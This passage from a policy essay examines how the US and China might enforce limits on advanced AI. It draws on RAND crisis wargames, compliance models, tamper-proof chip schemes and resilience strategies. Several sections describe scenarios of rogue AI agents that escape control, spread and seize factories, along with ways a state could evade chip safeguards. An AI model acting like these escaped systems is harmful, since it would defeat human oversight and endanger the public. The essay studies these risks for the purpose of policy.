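His report is evidence that people close to government are thinking about attacks, but only weak evidence that a government would order one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up far more detailed plans to attack China's nuclear sites in 1963, and no president used them. Researchers have begun running the kind of exercise he recommends, including a game described in RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

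The angriest published reply came from Global Times, a Chinese newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. Its opinion piece *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers or chip plants could count as a strategic threat, and called for open cooperation on AI. It also described the report as advocating strikes, though Stokes's recommendation does not go that far. The piece is a fair sign that Beijing would not accept an attack on a data centre as a limited safety measure, though it is not a statement of policy.

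Whether China would sabotage American AI is harder to judge. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, according to CNAS, but it does not guide Chinese developers the way it guides Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that limits on the industry and the government's priorities have pushed Chinese companies towards other kinds of progress. Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. A government with these views has little reason to risk a war over an American laboratory, although a few more years of rapid progress could change those views.

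American leaders talk differently. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is ahead. A country that is ahead and believes the winner takes everything resembles the likely attacker that Burdette and Demelash describe. If the United States reached AGI first, the more plausible attack would be an American one on a Chinese project that was catching up, though even that would be improbable while China could retaliate with nuclear missiles.

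## What do officials choose in simulated AI crises?

No government is known to have had to decide whether to stop a rival's dangerous AI system by force. Researchers have gathered analysts and current or former American officials, told them that such a system exists, and asked what the president should do. In the scenario closest to A's problem, many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, although they did not know who was behind a wave of cyberattacks on the United States. In other scenarios, players wanted to speed up American AI or could not agree on whether to confront or work with China.

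### What a game can show

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers and discuss what they would do in an invented crisis. A wargame usually adds an opposing team and rules that determine what each move achieves. RAND has long used an exercise format called "The Day After", at first to study nuclear proliferation. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, it ran an exercise about a conflict between Iran and the United States six times in the first half of 1995.

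When an attack doesn't happen, historians can rarely prove that a threat prevented it. Games can supply evidence of this. In Tantalus, a game its designers describe in War on the Rocks, each player chooses an action before hearing the other players' threats, so researchers know what the player originally intended.

In RAND's Infinite Potential series of AI exercises, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. They hear a briefing about events 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and make a recommendation. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. RAND ran 52 of them in about a year, on nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven.

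### A Chinese race to AGI

In the Two Moonshots scenario, which RAND ran six times, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion trying to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks for government support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that players often wanted more investment and looser energy rules. Players also saw ways to give American laboratories sensitive or even classified data. None of these measures requires action against China.

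They disagreed about what to do beyond that. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first would give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, a cooperative understanding, with China. Players' positions depended largely on whether they believed in a first-mover advantage, meaning a lead that the first country to reach AGI could keep. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, faster than the government's normal procedures would allow.

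Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought there was to act. They wanted to know whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were technically credible, and whether the winner's advantage would last. These questions concern the chance and size of a loss, which A needs to know to make its decision. The players had no good way to estimate either.

### A cyberattack of unknown origin

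The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them senior enough to count as principals. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last session consisted entirely of officials.

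The response players wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking for China's help, so players wanted to identify the attacker before choosing a response.

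The officials did not want to wait for proof before defending themselves. Whoever was responsible, they would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised and prepare to disable dangerous machines. They also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

Once they knew the cause, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. All four also wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis. The incident line that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could become that channel.

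A's uncertainty is of a similar kind, since it may not know whether B's government or only the company removed the safeguards.

### A system that shuts out American spies

Cyber Surprise is the scenario most like the case of A and B, because the players worry about a system that a rival runs at home. RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior security officials. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the results.

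The players learn that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that writes, analyses and repairs software. It is fixing the weaknesses that American spies have used for years to get into Chinese networks, so they are losing access. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications, and also Taiwan, just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing, but a third party or an AI that had escaped its operators could also be responsible.

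Many players argued for sabotaging LING MAO or using the access while it lasted. Others suggested stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" and thought the danger of a lasting shift in power could justify risking retaliation. They took this view despite having little reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do or how far comparable American models had progressed.

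Doubt about the attacker made players hesitate to confront China in Robot Insurgency, but many players in Cyber Surprise argued for sabotage despite the same doubt. One likely reason is that they would have lost the means to act if they had waited for better evidence. They also had an obvious target, since LING MAO was Chinese regardless of who had launched the attacks. A could face the same time pressure if its hackers could get into B's data centre through a security flaw and B's system was getting better at finding such flaws.

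LING MAO had broken no agreement. The players first learned that it had repaired China's own software, and any government is entitled to repair its own software. Their reaction is therefore evidence that a state might sabotage a rival's AI out of fear for its own position, but not that it would enforce a safety rule.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* series has also tested how Americans respond to sabotage. In seven games between June 2025 and April 2026, China stirred up domestic anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. Players struggled to identify who was responsible and choose a response quickly enough for it to be useful. This might encourage a saboteur, at least one that can hide among protesters and ordinary criminals.

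### Games about the race itself

All players in an Infinite Potential session are on the same side, so no Chinese team can retaliate. RAND's newer game, Breakwater, covers the rivalry between the United States and China. RAND uses it to study when either country would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's AI, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. By April 2026, RAND had published the design with "initial observations and hypotheses" from early plays, but it is too early to cite Breakwater as evidence of how often players attack.

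In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies, all trying to develop "radically transformative AI". It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules the next year. In 2024 its developers published lessons from 43 games run over four years.

Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying its system, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The developers said this concern had been growing. They also found that companies tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it internally. The developers considered international cooperation crucial to avoiding a catastrophe.

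The facilitators' "sometimes" does not give a rate, and their lessons come from experience rather than a controlled experiment. The lessons also seem to conflict with Burdette and Demelash's analysis, which suggests that the leading country is more likely to attack than the trailing one. The game may make it easier for the trailing side to attack because the designers included transformative AI, so players know it is possible, while many members of a real cabinet might doubt it.

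### Attack, sabotage, bargain or wait?

| Game | What looked dangerous | What players favoured | How sure they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots, 6 sessions | A Chinese plan to reach AGI in a year | Often faster American AI; some wanted to hold China back, others to bargain | Unsure whether the plan was realistic |
| Robot Insurgency, 4 sessions | A deadly cyberattack, then uncontrolled AI agents | Defence at once; force if China was guilty, cooperation if it was not | Wanted to know the attacker before confronting China |
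| Cyber Surprise, 6 sessions | A Chinese system that closed off American spying | Many wanted sabotage; some suggested theft | Argued for action with the attacker still unknown |
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | A rival close to deploying transformative AI | Sometimes military action by a government that was behind | The game assumes that the technology is possible |

Sabotage appealed most to players who thought that a rival was about to gain a lasting advantage and that they were running out of time to stop it. Bargaining appealed to those who feared the technology itself more than they feared China. In Robot Insurgency, players discussed war with China in response to an attack that had already killed Americans. Force is much easier to justify in that case than against a system in a Chinese data centre that has done no visible harm.

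Beliefs about first-mover advantage seem to matter as much in these simulations as in game-theory models, where the prospect of a permanent lead removes much of the reason to cooperate. If real officials think the same way, A's decision may depend less on how clearly B broke the agreement than on whether A's advisers expect B's lead to last. A might then ignore a serious breach that brought B little power, but resort to sabotage over a trivial one that seemed likely to give B a lasting lead.

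### How much the games prove

The players in Cyber Surprise could recommend risking Chinese retaliation without facing any. They also played the president's advisers, not the president. Kennedy and Johnson both declined to order attacks that some of their officials wanted, so even a perfectly realistic exercise of this type might overstate how often a government would act.

The scenario also steers players toward certain choices. For Robot Insurgency, RAND's researchers deliberately emphasized the loss of control over AI, and in the second turn they told the players who was responsible, which a real government might never learn. The organizers also supply the options, and it is hard to choose to wait in a two-hour meeting meant to produce a recommendation for the president. In a game described in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked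 all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. A different moderator might have judged that the embargo had no such effect.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) notes that wargames commonly have small samples and results that may not apply elsewhere. The three RAND scenarios had 16 sessions in total. People in the same room persuade each other, so the 50 players in Robot Insurgency are closer to four observations than to 50. Smith and colleagues drew their themes from notetakers' records of what players discussed. RAND plans to wait for many more runs before judging which policies are best.

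Most of the evidence is also about Americans, who sometimes play the Chinese side as well. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis game in which the Chinese team backed down against an American team led by people. The Chinese team attacked Kinmen and Matsu, island groups held by Taiwan, when it faced an AI team that signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation. This fits the idea that visible resolve deters, but the "Chinese" players were Americans, who may have reacted as Americans would expect China to.

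A wider range of people now takes part in these simulations. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country acted as cabinet members in an AI crisis. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 members of Congress considered how to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. But a government defending its own networks has a much simpler decision than A does.

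None of the three RAND scenarios involves a broken treaty, which is the most serious gap for A's purposes. A treaty might make players bolder, because they could point to a promise and ask allies for help. It might also make them more patient, because they could try inspections and sanctions first. RAND could test this fairly cheaply by running two versions of Cyber Surprise, identical except that in one China has signed an agreement forbidding LING MAO.

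## Can an agreement hold without outside coercion?

An agreement enforces itself when each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. If B cheats, it loses A's restraint or some benefit it values, and A does not have to sabotage or bomb anything. Such agreements could plausibly limit how A and B train AI. They are less reliable for the limit in the example, because B can gain from running a finished model for months before A finds out.

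### One exchange between two states

Suppose A and B each gain 3 a year while both keep the agreement. If B cheats, it gains 5 in the first year, before A finds out. A then stops complying too, and both gain only 1 a year from then on. Compared with complying, cheating leaves B 2 ahead after the first year, level after the second and worse off from the third. B therefore has good reason to comply unless it cares very little about the future.

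Now suppose a year of cheating gives B a lead that A can never close. B keeps gaining 5 a year whatever A does, so it loses nothing when A stops cooperating. The agreement fails even though A detects the breach and responds as promised.

Real governments would be less sure of the outcome. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model a breach as the start of a race that either side might win. They set the value of the agreement at 1. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides. Breaking the agreement is then a mistake if

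W × (1 − c) × p < 1,

where W is the value of winning, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the side that cheats first wins if it does not.

If W is 1.5 and c is 10%, B should comply as long as p is below 74%. Quick detection keeps p near 50%, since A can start racing soon after B does. A lasting advantage pushes p towards 100%, and B then gains by cheating unless c is above about 33%. Aarne and Petrie give a different threshold for this case, but it does not follow from their formula. The result depends heavily on W, the value B places on winning. If W is 2 and c is still 10%, the limit on p drops to 56%.

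The model somewhat overstates how stable agreements are, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. If defeat were worth 0.3, the 74% limit would fall to about 68%.

A state that is ahead may refuse to sign. With W still at 1.5, a government that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning should join only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. Its rival could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more. Each government also has to know that the other takes the danger seriously. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour faster development until coordination is based on common knowledge of the risks.

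### Responses fixed in advance

Cancelling the whole agreement is too large a response to a late report, so A would hesitate to do it, and B would know that. A and B could instead write a schedule of smaller responses into the agreement. This would require a limit that A can suspend without running an unsupervised system of its own, such as an additional cap on the computing power that each uses for AI research.

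| What B does | A's response | What restores the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Files a report late | Inspectors check more of B's jobs | The missing report |
| Refuses an inspection | A withholds its own records and raises its research cap by a tenth | The inspection |
| Runs an unsupervised system | A drops its research cap but keeps people watching its systems | A shutdown, then a year of extra inspections |

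A schedule like this makes a response more likely, because A's leaders do not have to devise one during a crisis. B can also recognise the response as the scheduled one, especially if A announces it over a line like the US-China incident channel. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator could regain trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, although discovering one secret data centre would leave A wondering how many others there were.

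The schedule also lets B weigh each breach against a known penalty. B might decide that refusing an inspection is worth allowing A a tenth more research, and refuse whenever it has something to hide. Repeated small breaches would therefore have to count as a large one.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point to an earlier automatic penalty, the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any party to the deal could report serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, and the UN's sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A single permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China called the step invalid, and Iran did not give way. The snapback produced a decision, which the Council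 often cannot do, but it could not make every country carry the decision out.

Automatic penalties can also punish the innocent, and Patell and Guest see no easy answer. A false alarm could be disastrous if nobody can halt the penalty, but if somebody can, a powerful violator may get them to do so.

### Chips that prove or limit their own use

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would build part of the agreement into the AI chips. Each chip would have a second, smaller "guarantee processor" that can produce verifiable statements about what the chip has done. A sealed enclosure would protect both and disable the device if anyone tampered with it. B could then show that a job complied with the agreement without handing over the data, which would ease Daley's worry that inspectors would learn too much.

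In the milder version, the chips only provide proof. B can run whatever it likes and can stop providing proof at any time, but stopping would warn A. In the stricter version, the chips block forbidden work, which might include large training runs that lack authorization. Aarne and Petrie also suggest requiring users to spend a minimum amount of computing on supervising each model they deploy. That comes close to the promise A and B made, though no chip can verify that the person at the screen is paying attention.

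Someone has to write the rules and change them as AI develops. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, each member of a small group of major states or blocs would hold a cryptographic key, and the chips would accept new rules only if all of them had signed. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old one. If the members could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the current ones.

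With only A and B in the group, extending the rules becomes a serious problem. If both must sign, either can refuse, letting the rules expire and locking every AI chip in both countries. If one signature is enough, B can agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose that every chip should allow a baseline of harmless computing, whatever the governments decide, but they expect this to be very hard to build.

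A state might also refuse the chips because it suspects a back door. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a weakness in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot. A and B could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each could supply its own guarantee processor, with the chip working only when both processors agree. That would add to the cost, but probably not much compared with the price of the AI chip.

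Joint design would not protect against unintended flaws. If B found a way to remove the restrictions on all its chips at once, A's would still be restricted while B raced ahead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think the milder version would probably be more stable, since A could respond with unrestricted chips as soon as it caught B cheating. But both sides would then have a great deal of computing power ready for a race if the agreement collapsed.

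Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexHEG could take several years to develop. Governments would also have to register the millions of chips made without it, recall some of them and watch for secret stockpiles.

### Benefits that a violator loses

A can also make the agreement worth more to B by adding something B wants. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would adopt standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that let outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI. Companies would join so they could charge governments higher prices and avoid being shut out of lucrative markets. These incentives would give good leverage over an exporter but little over the company in the provincial city, whose customers are mostly at home.

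Access to the best AI models might matter more to B's government. Aarne and Petrie describe how A could share a model on flexHEG chips so that B can use it privately but cannot copy the weights or remove the safeguards. A could also make this access irrevocable, which would reassure B but leave A with nothing to withdraw after a breach. A licence that expired every few months would give A leverage, but B would have reason to fear depending on it.

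Patell and Guest consider a deposit in which a state keeps many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and uses them over the internet. If the state broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Their paper is about the United States promising not to threaten other countries' survival, but A and B could both make such deposits to back a promise to limit AI.

The deposit would have to be very large. In the race model, with W at 1.5, c at 10% and p at 95%, cheating is worth about 1.28. B will comply only if the benefits it would lose are worth more than 0.28, or over a quarter of everything else the agreement gives it. Even a deposit that large may not deter cheating for long, because a country that AI has made rich could easily replace some lost chips. Patell and Guest suggest letting the deposit grow over time, or even adding historical treasures, which AI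 cannot make more plentiful. They also warn that a state powerful enough to win the race might take its chips back by force.

### Making a rival's lead less frightening

A has less need to enforce anything if B's progress does not threaten it. Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, builds on this idea. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI abroad and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would prepare its society for trouble by protecting infrastructure better, making cybersecurity far stronger and planning how to recover from disasters.

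Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. In his view, peace held because neither superpower could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither would have gained by striking first. He thinks AI developers should hide, disperse and harden their facilities for the same reason.

His strategy depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, B never gets a sudden, decisive lead, and A can wait and still catch up. Resilience would also make winning the race less valuable, since B could do less to a country that can withstand cyberattacks and keep its economy running.

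RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy depends less on that forecast. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

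Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues sets out the drawbacks of protection. A country pays for most of it in advance, heavy security slows the research it protects, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. But a government can start without anyone else's consent, and it may even gain by doing so. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) explores scenarios in which small advantages in resilience grow into a decisive competitive edge.

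### Proving restraint

Patell and Guest ask how a country that is ahead could convince its rivals that it will not use AI to threaten their survival. They discuss the United States, but the problem is the one Powell described, that a promise made today may not bind a state that is much stronger tomorrow. Leaders can also change their minds, or lose office to people with other aims.

An expensive gesture is weak evidence that a government is peaceful. An aggressive government would gladly pay for the same gesture, because it gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it builds up its lead. Public promises are somewhat better evidence because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign rival.

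Patell and Guest therefore combine several modest measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand a larger role before any first strike and closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. More speculatively, engineers might build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would have to check that these weapons could not be fooled and that no ordinary weapons were held in reserve.

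Patell and Guest concede that all this would probably not satisfy a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to abuse it. They reply that real rivals will be much less certain. Suppose China saw a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The overall chance of abuse would be about 12%. Measures that cut only the last figure to 25% would halve the overall chance to about 6%, which might be enough to prevent a war. This is a good reply for a government with moderate fears, but it would do little to reassure one whose fears are already extreme.

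### A system that nobody controls

A government's promise of restraint does not bind an AI system that has escaped the government's control. Backup power stations and well-drilled hospitals would help in a limited accident, but a system much more capable than its opponents might get around them. Rideout does not restrict the pace of AI development, so it would not stop anyone from building such a system.

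Mazarr answers that the danger may well come as a growing number of serious but separate incidents, including losses of control, and that societies can build up resistance to them. His idea of resilience also includes work on keeping AI under control. This plan is sensible if people can recover from the first serious failure, but otherwise resilience comes too late, and only a limit that both A and B keep would have helped.

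### Training limits and deployment limits

| Design | Limits on training | Limits on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal suspension | Good if training takes months | Poor unless A notices within weeks |
| Chips that only provide proof | Good, because a cheat needs many chips | Fair for large-scale use, poor for a few chips |
| Chips that enforce rules | Good | Good while every copy of the weights stays on such chips |
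| Benefits that B can lose | Can deter a breach but not undo it | Good if A can detect the breach |

Reciprocal suspension suits a training breach because the breakout time is longer. Withdrawing benefits works better against a deployment breach, because B loses them for as long as the system runs and can get them back by switching it off.

With flexHEG, the chance of catching a cheat depends on how many doctored chips the cheat needs. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If B had slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 63%. With 100 doctored chips it would be about 10%, and with 10 it would be 1%. A forbidden training run needs thousands of chips, but ten could run a few copies of a finished model.

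The stricter chips could get around this by keeping the model's weights from ever reaching an ordinary machine. The developer would have to train the model on such chips from the start, and a single compromised device could let a copy out. It is too late to do this for the system in the provincial city, because B's weights are already on ordinary chips.
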